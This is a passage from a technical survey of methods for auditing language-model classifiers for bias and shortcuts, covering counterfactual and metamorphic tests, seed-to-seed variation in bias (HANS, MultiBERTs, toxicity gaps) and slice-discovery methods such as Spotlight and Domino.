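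The rates are harder to interpret as amounts of bias. The dictionary includes substitutions such as "American" for "Chinese" and "CEO" for "Assistant", which can change what a financial report means. The study also doesn't compare these substitutions with neutral edits, such as replacing one company's name with another's, so some of the label changes may reflect general instability. Hadj Kacem and colleagues take the encoders' lower rates as a reason to prefer small classifiers, but a model that labelled every sentence "neutral" would have a rate of zero.

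The paper also looks for ways to make testing more efficient, since few pairs reveal anything. The three encoders shared over 94% of the pairs that changed their labels. This figure needs some caution because DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa have identical rates in every category and the same revealing pairs. That would be surprising for two different models, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The generative models shared few revealing pairs with the encoders, but an encoder's probabilities still helped find the revealing pairs for one generative model, FinMA. Hadj Kacem and colleagues ranked the pairs by how far the edit moved DistilRoBERTa's probabilities, whether or not its label changed. Testing the top 20% on FinMA found 73% of its label changes, compared with about 20% for a random selection. For FinGPT, the top 20% did no better than a random selection. An auditor can use a smaller model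 to choose which pairs to test first, but not to decide that the remaining pairs are safe.

### Metamorphic relations

In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a particular way. CheckList's invariance tests are an example. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) applied six such rules to chatbots. They used 385 loaded questions, such as whether men or women are lazier, and counted an answer as biased if the model picked a group, agreed with the claim or tried to justify it.

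Four of the rules add a sentence before the question: a statement that the question is hypothetical, an appeal to academic curiosity, an instruction to assume that both groups are in identical circumstances, or a loosely related sentence from another dataset. The other two rules reverse the attribute, such as by changing "more intelligent" to "less intelligent", or swap the order of the groups. In each case, a fair model should still decline to choose.

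Six models and six rules gave 36 comparisons with the original questions. Of these, 14 showed significant changes, when chance alone would produce about two, and 13 of the 14 changes were towards more biased answers. The loosely related sentence had the largest effect. It reduced the share of unbiased answers from LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small open model, from 61.3% to 33.8%. All six models are now old, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the exact rates.

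Some of the added sentences may do more than rephrase the question. For example, Salimian and colleagues inserted "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded" before asking whether men or women are lazier. If the model then answers differently, it is sensitive to context, but it isn't clear that it had a bias the original question failed to reveal.

Swapping the order of the groups had no significant effect on any model's overall results. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave unbiased answers 64.4% of the time in both orders. But in one example, the swap changed its answer about tall and skinny people from neutral to "I choose tall people". Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall results, so an auditor also needs to compare the answers question by question.

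### Finding biases nobody named in advance

A person normally has to choose which attribute to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this choice for generative models that write out their reasoning before deciding on job, loan and university applications.

The method sorts the applications into ten clusters and gives another language model three applications from each cluster. Without access to any decisions, that model suggests features that might affect them and writes instructions for adding and removing each feature. A check, which removed 42% of the candidates, discards features whose edits also change something else. The model under test then decides on both versions of each application, starting with a small batch and continuing with larger ones for features that still look promising.

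The statistical test uses only the applications where the decision changes. If the model accepts $b$ applications only with the feature and $c$ only without it, McNemar's test compares the two numbers, and for large samples

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Suppose that among 2,500 loan applications, the model approves 220 only with the feature and 130 only without it. The feature raises the approval rate by 90/2,500 = 3.6 percentage points, and $z$ is 4.8. A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Hadj Kacem and colleagues counted every changed decision, which here would give a rate of 14%, although 260 of the 350 changes cancel out. To limit false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues use a stricter significance threshold as the number of features grows.

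They also check how often the model's reasoning cites the feature as a justification. They drop the feature if this happens in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because they are looking for influences that reading the reasoning would miss. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. Its reasoning rarely cited religion, and in one pair it described the same debt as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

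Across seven models, the method found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The method also found some biases that the earlier work had not covered. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates for a job whose description didn't mention languages. "Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, so someone still has to judge whether a preference for formal writing is unfair.

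Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain features. The method found 34 of the 40 preferences they had told the model to conceal, and correctly filtered out all 40 that the model stated openly. But it can't find a bias linked to a feature that the suggesting model never proposes. Most of the method should also work for BERT classifiers. They don't produce written reasoning, so an auditor would skip the check for openly stated preferences and run only the paired comparisons.

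### How valid are the tests?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 77 papers containing 90 bias tests based on prompts or sentence templates. In 11% of the tests, it was unclear what kind of bias the researchers meant to measure, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model should behave. In about 71%, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of words to represent groups, and in 20% they didn't list the words. The review left out models fine-tuned as classifiers, so its criticisms apply most directly to tests like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

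One test has a model fill in the country in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and treats a preference for some countries over others as ethnic bias. But Somalia has a coast and Austria doesn't, so it is debatable whether an unbiased model should assign them equal probability. Other tests compare how positive a model's sentences about different groups are, so they miss flattering stereotypes, such as Asian people being good at maths.

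Also, 68% of the tests covered only the underlying language model, not any use of it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that clearly linked bias in such a model to its behaviour in a generative application, and of only weak evidence of a link for classifiers. A bad CrowS-Pairs score for BERT is therefore only a reason to test the classifiers built on it.

Van der Wal proposes remedies from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. A bias score should first be reliable, meaning that it stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Designers can check whether annotators agree about the items, whether the items give consistent results, and whether the score stays similar when the prompt is reworded or the seed is changed.

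A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so designers also need to check its validity. They can compare it with other measures of the same bias and with harm in a realistic task. Several such comparisons have found no positive correlation between measures that supposedly capture the same bias. If an intervention removes the measured bias, the harm should also fall. The score should not merely track another property, such as a model's general ability. For example, a small model that can't interpret the prompt may answer almost at random and look unbiased. The test items should also cover every part of the bias that the designers claim to measure.

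Van der Wal also recommends deciding which harm a test should predict and what score would be acceptable before building the test, and afterwards publishing the uses for which it has not been validated. These steps take time, but a good score is hard to interpret without them.

### What a clean result rules out

If a classifier gives both versions the same label in all of 3,000 independent pairs, we can say with 95% confidence that it changes its label for fewer than about 0.1% of such pairs. This bound applies to similar texts with the same kind of edit. Pairs built from a few templates are not really independent, so 3,000 of them provide weaker evidence.

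A test that finds no bias from names gives little evidence about bias from dialect, home address or other cues to a person's group that the edits left unchanged. It also doesn't show that the labels are right. The invented toxicity classifier from earlier, which flags harmless comments more often when they mention a religion, could pass a test that replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" if it treats both words the same way. To catch this bias, an auditor would have to compare comments with and without any mention of religion. An auditor who sees only labels would also miss a drop in the probability of "harmless" from 0.95 to 0.55, even though a drop of that size could change the label on a slightly different comment.

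Similarly, passing a challenge set is evidence only about the shortcut it targets and the kinds of sentence it contains. The result does not necessarily carry over to a retrained model, because BERT models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds can have nearly equal MNLI accuracy but very different HANS scores.

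## Training runs with equal accuracy and unequal bias

Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data, with the same settings but different random seeds, produces two different models. If the dataset is large, the models will usually have almost the same test accuracy, but one may rely on a shortcut or a stereotype much more than the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training recipe, meaning the model design, data and settings, is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. One way to write the set of such models is

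$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model that the design allows, $R(f)$ is a model's expected loss on new examples from that source, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest expected loss any of them reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The equation $x + y = 10$ has a similar problem. Many pairs of numbers solve it, and checking the sum won't reveal which pair someone picked. Test accuracy can't separate the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ either, so the seed in effect picks one. In fine-tuning, the seed mainly sets the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training examples, which have nothing to do with the task.

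An underspecified training recipe could produce either of the two review classifiers described earlier. Both score 95%, but one uses exclamation marks as a cue.

Some shortcuts have a different cause. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. If the doctors relied on information that the photo doesn't otherwise show, the most accurate model for such photos has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and it should affect every training run in much the same way. But if changing the seed changes how much a model uses a cue and leaves its accuracy the same, the model didn't need the cue to reach that accuracy.

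This comparison works best on large datasets, because on small ones accuracy also varies between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five fine-tuning seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on COPA, a small reasoning test, but only 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger dataset. No seed, including the popular choice 42, was better on every task.

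### One hundred BERTs on HANS

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Only the added layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

On HANS, the scores varied most for pairs where the second sentence rearranges words from the first and doesn't follow from it.

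| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
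| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across training runs. HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each kind, so the choice of test pairs can shift a score by only about 3 points either way. The BERT in the original HANS study scored 0% on these swaps, which is within the range but well below the average. A run with a higher score would have made the evidence that BERT ignores word order look weaker.

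On average, two models picked at random from the 100 gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs. Even comparing their MNLI answers one by one would have given little reason to expect such different HANS scores.

All 100 models failed on the passive pairs, but the earlier retraining on HANS-like pairs showed that a model can avoid this failure and still have good MNLI accuracy. Changing the seed therefore explores only part of $\mathcal{F}^*$, and equally accurate models can differ by more than the spread across seeds.

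D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but again varied widely on HANS. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score is therefore hardly more likely to yield a good HANS score than choosing a run at random. Scores on different challenge sets were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a run that avoids one shortcut may still use another.

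McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally good low points, and that the starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that models that handle word-overlap pairs well lie in a separate region of parameter space from those that handle them poorly.

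### Gender correlations at equal accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues used the same five pretrained models to study gender stereotypes on two tasks. In the first, a model rates how similar two sentences are. For each profession on a list, they measured how much more similar the model rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each profession in US employment statistics. In the second, a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to in Winogender-style sentences. They measured how much the pronoun's gender changes the probability that the model links it to the profession.

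| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Gender correlation | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0% to 96.5% | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

Earlier researchers had compared different types of pronoun-resolution system and found gender correlations from 0.31 to 0.55. Changing only the random seed produced a spread just as wide. More accurate models did not clearly have stronger correlations, and D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a model can be accurate without learning strong gender correlations. But no run had a correlation close to zero, so they haven't shown that this recipe can produce an accurate model with no gender correlation.

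A correlation measures how closely a model's preferences follow the employment statistics, but not how large those preferences are. A model with tiny preferences would still score 1 if they followed the statistics perfectly.

The published statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 30% of the variance in gender correlation on the sentence similarity task and 25% on the pronoun task, and that the fine-tuning seed accounted for the rest. Five pretrained models are too few to estimate these shares precisely.

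In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) used many more pretraining seeds, pretraining BERT-base 25 times and releasing all 25 models. For each one, they trained five coreference models, which match pronouns to the people they refer to. They kept BERT's weights fixed during this step, so the five models differed only in the small classifier on top.

Accuracy on Winogender was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. The correlation between the models' gender bias and the employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from the classifiers, but much of it came from the pretraining seed. A researcher who downloaded only one of the 25 models could have concluded that BERT has either almost no gender bias or a lot of it on this test, depending on the model.

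### Testing a remedy across seeds

This much variation makes it hard to tell whether a remedy for bias works. If the correlation is 0.35 in one model and 0.25 in another trained with the remedy, the difference could be due to the seed alone.

Sellam and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps "he" and "she" at random in the pretraining text to weaken the link between gender and profession. They trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of the original number, on the altered text. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and accuracy barely changed. They could compare each treated model directly with the original it started from, and most improved.

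To check whether this was due to chance, they used a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly draws 25 seeds from the original 25, allowing repeats, does the same with the test's 60 occupations, and recalculates the average change. They repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value, which is the share of draws in which the treatment did not help, was 0.001.

They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from scratch. The average correlation was lower still, at 0.19 compared with about 0.26 for the shorter treatment, but the p-value for the difference was 0.132. Resampling only the seeds and treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have given a p-value of 0.005. Ignoring the small number of occupations would therefore have led to far too much confidence that pretraining from scratch, which takes much more compute, was better.

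### Unequal error rates in toxicity classifiers

The seed can also change how a classifier treats different groups of texts. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models, BERT among them, to flag toxic posts. They compared texts that mention a religion with texts that don't, and measured how far each model was from equalized odds:

$$\text{gap} = \max\big(\,|TPR_1 - TPR_0|,\; |FPR_1 - FPR_0|\,\big)$$

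$TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true and false positive rates, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for texts that do and don't mention religion. The invented toxicity classifier from earlier has a gap of 0.06.

Across runs that differed only in their seed, the largest model, DeBERTa-large, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts) of 0.79 to 0.80 on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. Its gap, however, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. With a gap of 0.30, a model might flag 5% of harmless posts that don't mention religion and 35% of those that do. Some seeds gave one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness among the models tested, and others gave one of the worst.

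On Jigsaw, a much larger set of comments on news articles, the gap varied by at most 0.05. Baldini and colleagues suggest that training on more data is more stable. Part of the spread on HateXplain may also be measurement error. The gap is the larger of two absolute differences, so random errors in small groups of test posts tend to push it up.

On Jigsaw, adding training data generally kept shrinking the bias gap after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who stops collecting data once accuracy stops rising may stop too early. A cheaper remedy is to adjust a finished model's outputs, which requires no retraining. One such method cut BERT's gap for religion on Jigsaw from 0.18 to 0.08.

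### Separating biased models from noisy tests

A bias score can change with the random seed because the models differ in bias or because the test is unreliable. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained BERT-base and BERT-large five times each and ran common bias tests on all ten models. After fine-tuning, the five BERT-base models had nearly equal accuracy on film reviews, averaging 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But their stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs items about religion averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. On StereoSet's items about religion, the same models averaged 51.8%, almost neutral.

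If each model chose at random between the two sentences in each item, the standard deviation across models would be about 4.9 points on the 105 CrowS-Pairs items about religion. With only five models, the observed 8.0 isn't clearly different. On the 516 items about race, random choice would give 2.2 points, and Aribandi and colleagues measured 4.7, which is harder to attribute to chance. On many single items, the models split three to two, which looks like chance.

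Tests that compare distances between representations were even less stable. On some of them, two models trained in the same way showed associations in opposite directions. But one such measure, introduced in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), had a standard deviation of only 0.003 over three fine-tuning runs of a Llama model. Those runs all started from the same pretrained model, whereas Aribandi and colleagues repeated the pretraining.

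Test items can create apparent differences in accuracy too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The runs' error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar sentence pairs was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from chance on the particular test items. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality.

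A larger test set can separate the two explanations, because it reduces the effect of luck but not the real differences between models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did this with a language model that transcribes speech. They enlarged their test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings of speakers with different accents. The uncertainty interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the spread across training seeds hardly changed. So these models really did differ, though mostly in their overall transcription accuracy on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

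### Replications on newer and larger models

Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobooks. Across seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and 8.57 points on Common Voice. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst Common Voice score. For Black speakers in a third dataset, the error rate varied by 4.68 points.

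They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses its audio input. Across three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. But compression explained about 90% of the variation in the gaps between genders and between age groups. The seed mattered less after they increased the training data to 960 hours and made it more varied.

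Generative models looked more stable in *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size that went wrong during training. But models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

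Scores on gender-bias tests also varied a lot in these models. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects small, poorly built tests more than real differences in bias. The coin-toss calculation for CrowS-Pairs makes this plausible, but they did not test it. Their explanation also wouldn't account for the HANS results, where each score is based on about 1,000 pairs.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned much larger generative models on 128 examples. Over three runs, a model with 30 billion weights scored 96.1% (±0.1 points) on the task's own test set but 58.8% (±5.6) on HANS. They also tracked the models' scores on several challenge sets during training, after removing the part that ordinary test accuracy predicts. When one of these adjusted scores rose, another rose with it in some models and fell in others.

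The seed seems to affect individual bias scores more than the overall pattern of a model's biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 11 billion weights, with three seeds each and tested them for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another.

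Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again may therefore change the strength of a bias without removing its source.

### One checkpoint or the whole recipe

These experiments separate the properties of a single checkpoint from those of its training recipe. The runs share their data, design and settings, so only randomness can explain the differences between them. Properties common to all the runs are evidence about the recipe. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more likely to answer harmful requests. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from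 0.73 to 0.82.

Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to limit the conclusions from a single test to the checkpoint they tested. A conclusion about one checkpoint is enough for a company that uses one fixed model, since its users only interact with that checkpoint. But when the company retrains the model, it needs to repeat the test, even if the data and the accuracy haven't changed.

Comparing runs that differ only in their seed can't show which part of the training recipe causes a bias they share. To find out, researchers have to change one part and train several runs of each version, as Sellam and colleagues did with the swapped pronouns.

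A developer with several equally accurate models can also choose the least biased. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) calls such a collection a Rashomon set and offers ways to find the fairest models in it. The chosen model's bias score will be partly due to luck, so the developer should measure its bias again on new data. Choosing a model this way also doesn't make individual decisions less arbitrary. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calls it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person conflicting predictions. In the experiment with 100 BERTs, 28% of the MNLI examples got a correct label from some models and a wrong one from others. If the examples were loan applications, some applicants' results would depend on the random seed used in training.

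The main obstacle is the computing power needed to repeat pretraining. Sellam and colleagues needed about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips to pretrain BERT-base once, so their 25 runs used about 43,200 chip-hours, for a model that is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. The largest earlier set they list has ten models of 7 billion weights, and its intermediate checkpoints are not public. To get a set of much larger models with about the same test scores, a developer would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, for each one.

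Researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning, often with methods that train a small number of added weights, because this takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining. But all the runs inherit whatever the one pretrained model happened to learn. A handful of runs can also easily miss the worst outcomes. If one run in ten is badly biased, five runs have a 59% chance of including no badly biased run, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

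## Finding regions of the representation where errors concentrate

A model usually computes similar vectors for similar texts, so texts it gets wrong for the same reason should often lie close together in representation space. Slice discovery methods search for such clusters of errors. The auditor needs labelled examples, but doesn't have to guess in advance which group of texts is affected.

### The slice discovery problem

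Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built Domino, also gave the problem a formal definition. The inputs are a trained classifier $h$ and a set of labelled examples. Somewhere in the data is a hidden slice, with $S = 1$ for its members and $S = 0$ for everything else. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

$$P(h(X) = Y \mid S = 1) < P(h(X) = Y \mid S = 0) - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap that the auditor cares about. The output is a set of slicing functions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k$, each of which decides whether an example belongs to a suspected slice. The search succeeds if, for every weak slice $S_u$, some function $\psi_v$ satisfies

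$$P(S_u = 1 \mid \psi_v(X, Y) = 1) > \beta$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, more than 80% of the examples that the function picks must belong to the slice. The function doesn't have to find most of the slice, so one that picks only ten members of a thousand-example slice can pass.

The slice must also be coherent, meaning that one understandable concept covers its members. This rules out the set of all the classifier's mistakes.

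Most methods fit into a procedure with five steps:

1. Turn each held-out text into a vector, using the audited model's activations or a different model.
2. Group the vectors, taking the model's errors or losses into account.
3. Rank the groups by error rate or average loss.
4. Describe what the texts in the worst groups have in common.
5. Collect new texts that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

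The texts must be held out from training because a fine-tuned BERT gets nearly all its training items right. For the fourth step, an auditor can read the texts or use software. *SEAL* (2022) used language models such as GPT-3 to name each cluster of errors. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) instead checked which of 38 features, such as negation or a mention of religion, were unusually common in a slice. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the audited model accepted several sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on."

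The fifth step is needed partly because, as in audits of many attribute combinations, some groups will look bad by chance.

### How Spotlight works

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, searches for one high-loss region at a time. Each text $i$ has a vector $x_i$ from the model's final hidden layer and a loss $\ell_i$, which is $-\ln p$ if the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$. The method gives each text a weight

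$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the spotlight and $\tau$ its precision. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so a higher precision means a narrower spotlight. The method then looks for the centre and precision that give the highest weighted average loss:

$$\max_{\mu,\, \tau} \; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\, \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

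Without the minimum size $S$, the best spotlight would contain only the text with the highest loss.

This invented example uses six reviews and one coordinate instead of 768. The minimum size is 2, and both spotlights in the table have a precision of 0.5.

| Review | Position | Loss | Weight with centre at 7 | Weight with centre at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
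| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two possible labels, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer, so the model gets B, D, E and F wrong. B has the highest loss, but the model classifies both of its neighbours correctly. The spotlight centred on E has a weighted average loss of (0.5 × 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2) / 2 = 1.35, and the one centred on B has (0.5 × 0.1 + 2.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 2 = 1.25. No other spotlight that meets the minimum size has an average above 1.35, so the method picks D, E and F.

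To find another region, the method reduces the loss of each text it has already covered and searches again:

$$\ell_i' = \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\right)\ell_i$$

This reduces E's loss to 0 and halves the losses of D and F to 0.6. The second spotlight then centres on B, with an average loss of 1.25. But B alone contributes 96% of that loss, so this region is just one review with a high loss and two neighbours with low losses. The method will always return another spotlight, so someone has to check whether it contains a pattern.

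On real data, the search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset, then gradually shrinks the spotlight. For text, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum size to 5% of the dataset, because they saw no common theme in very small spotlights and the largest covered too much. A spotlight therefore can't isolate a group smaller than this minimum. In a test set of 20,000 items, the weights must add up to at least 1,000, so a group of 400 items that the model always gets wrong could make up at most 40% of a spotlight.

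### Amazon reviews and SQuAD

d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the film-review dataset, using 20,000 Amazon reviews that the model had not been trained on. Reading the reviews with the highest weights didn't reveal much, so they looked for words that were more common in each spotlight than in the whole sample.

The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, with words like "que", "como" and "las". The model consistently labelled them negative because it had been trained only on English. A test set of English film reviews could not have revealed this error disparity between languages. The second spotlight contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained comments about customer service, such as returning a product, which the model classified as extremely negative. The evidence for these two themes is weaker. For example, the most distinctive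 words in the second spotlight include "super", "wearing" and "job", which don't obviously suggest novels.

Sorting the reviews by loss would have been less useful, because the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. One, for example, called a CD "a waste of money" but was rated four or five stars. Mislabelled reviews are like B in the example, and the minimum size keeps them from dominating the search.

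The result was more ambiguous on SQuAD, a test in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The spotlights highlighted questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest average loss, although the method had no topic labels. Sorting questions by loss revealed only civil disobedience. But d'Eon and colleagues found little structure beyond these topics, and knowing the topic doesn't explain what the model gets wrong. They used only the vector at the classification marker, whereas this model makes a prediction at every token, so much of the relevant information may have been elsewhere.

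### What counts as similar

Spotlight groups texts by distance in the model's final layer. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), clusters each class separately. InfEmbed, from *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023), uses the effects of training examples. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of nearest neighbours.

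| Method | Texts are similar if | Source of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | they lie near the same centre | The audited model's final layer |
| GEORGE | they have the same true label and lie in the same cluster | The audited model's final layer |
| Domino | they lie in the same cluster and tend to share a true label and a predicted label | Usually a separate model |
| InfEmbed | the same training examples affect their losses in the same way | The audited model's gradients |
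| Manifold compactness | many nearest-neighbour links connect them | A separate model |

GEORGE relies on the fact that a classifier's prediction depends only on the final-layer vector. If two groups with the same true label have the same distribution of vectors, they must also have the same error rate. So if their error rates differ, their distributions must differ too. For example, if a model mislabels sarcastic positive reviews more often than other positive reviews, 40% of the time compared with 5%, then a larger share of the sarcastic reviews lies in the region that the model labels negative. This guarantees some separation between the groups, but the sarcastic reviews may not form a distinct cluster.

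Splitting by true label first is particularly useful for finding shortcuts. If a model treats exclamation marks as a sign of a negative review, a positive review with an exclamation mark may lie among many negative ones that the model classifies correctly. A spotlight on that region would have a low average loss. Among positive reviews alone, the ones with exclamation marks would stand out. GEORGE then retrains the model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. On four image datasets, this cut the worst group's error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% when the true groups were known.

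Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several overlapping clusters. It chooses the clusters that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is an example's vector, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted label. A higher $\gamma$ gives the labels more influence, which produces clusters with one kind of mistake. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice, drawn from photographs, medical images and brain recordings. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, and earlier methods in at most 23%.

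In their tests on trained photo classifiers, vectors from a separate model worked better than the classifier's own activations, with precision almost 15 percentage points higher among the top ten examples. The gap was much smaller for slices caused by a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. For these slices, sorting the photos by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also objects that separate models have no connection to the audited model's internal logic, so they can give inaccurate explanations. An auditor who can read the model's own activations has good reason to start with them when looking for shortcuts.

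InfEmbed groups mistakes that are "wrong for the same reason". It estimates how much a text's loss would change if the developer removed a given training example and retrained the model. Two texts are similar if the same training examples help or harm both. When the method considers only the last layer, the similarity of two texts works out as

$$(y - p)^\top (y' - p') \times x^\top x'$$

where $x$ is a text's final-layer vector, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the true label written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If a model gives two negative reviews a 90% chance of being positive, the first factor is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. For two mistakes in opposite directions it is −1.62. If one of the reviews is correctly classified with 99% confidence, it is only 0.018. The method therefore tends to separate mistakes from correct answers, and different kinds of mistakes from each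 other.

An auditor can also find the training examples that most increase the loss on a slice. In one test, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to the training X-rays of one age group. For the worst slice, about 80% of the most harmful training examples had the mark.

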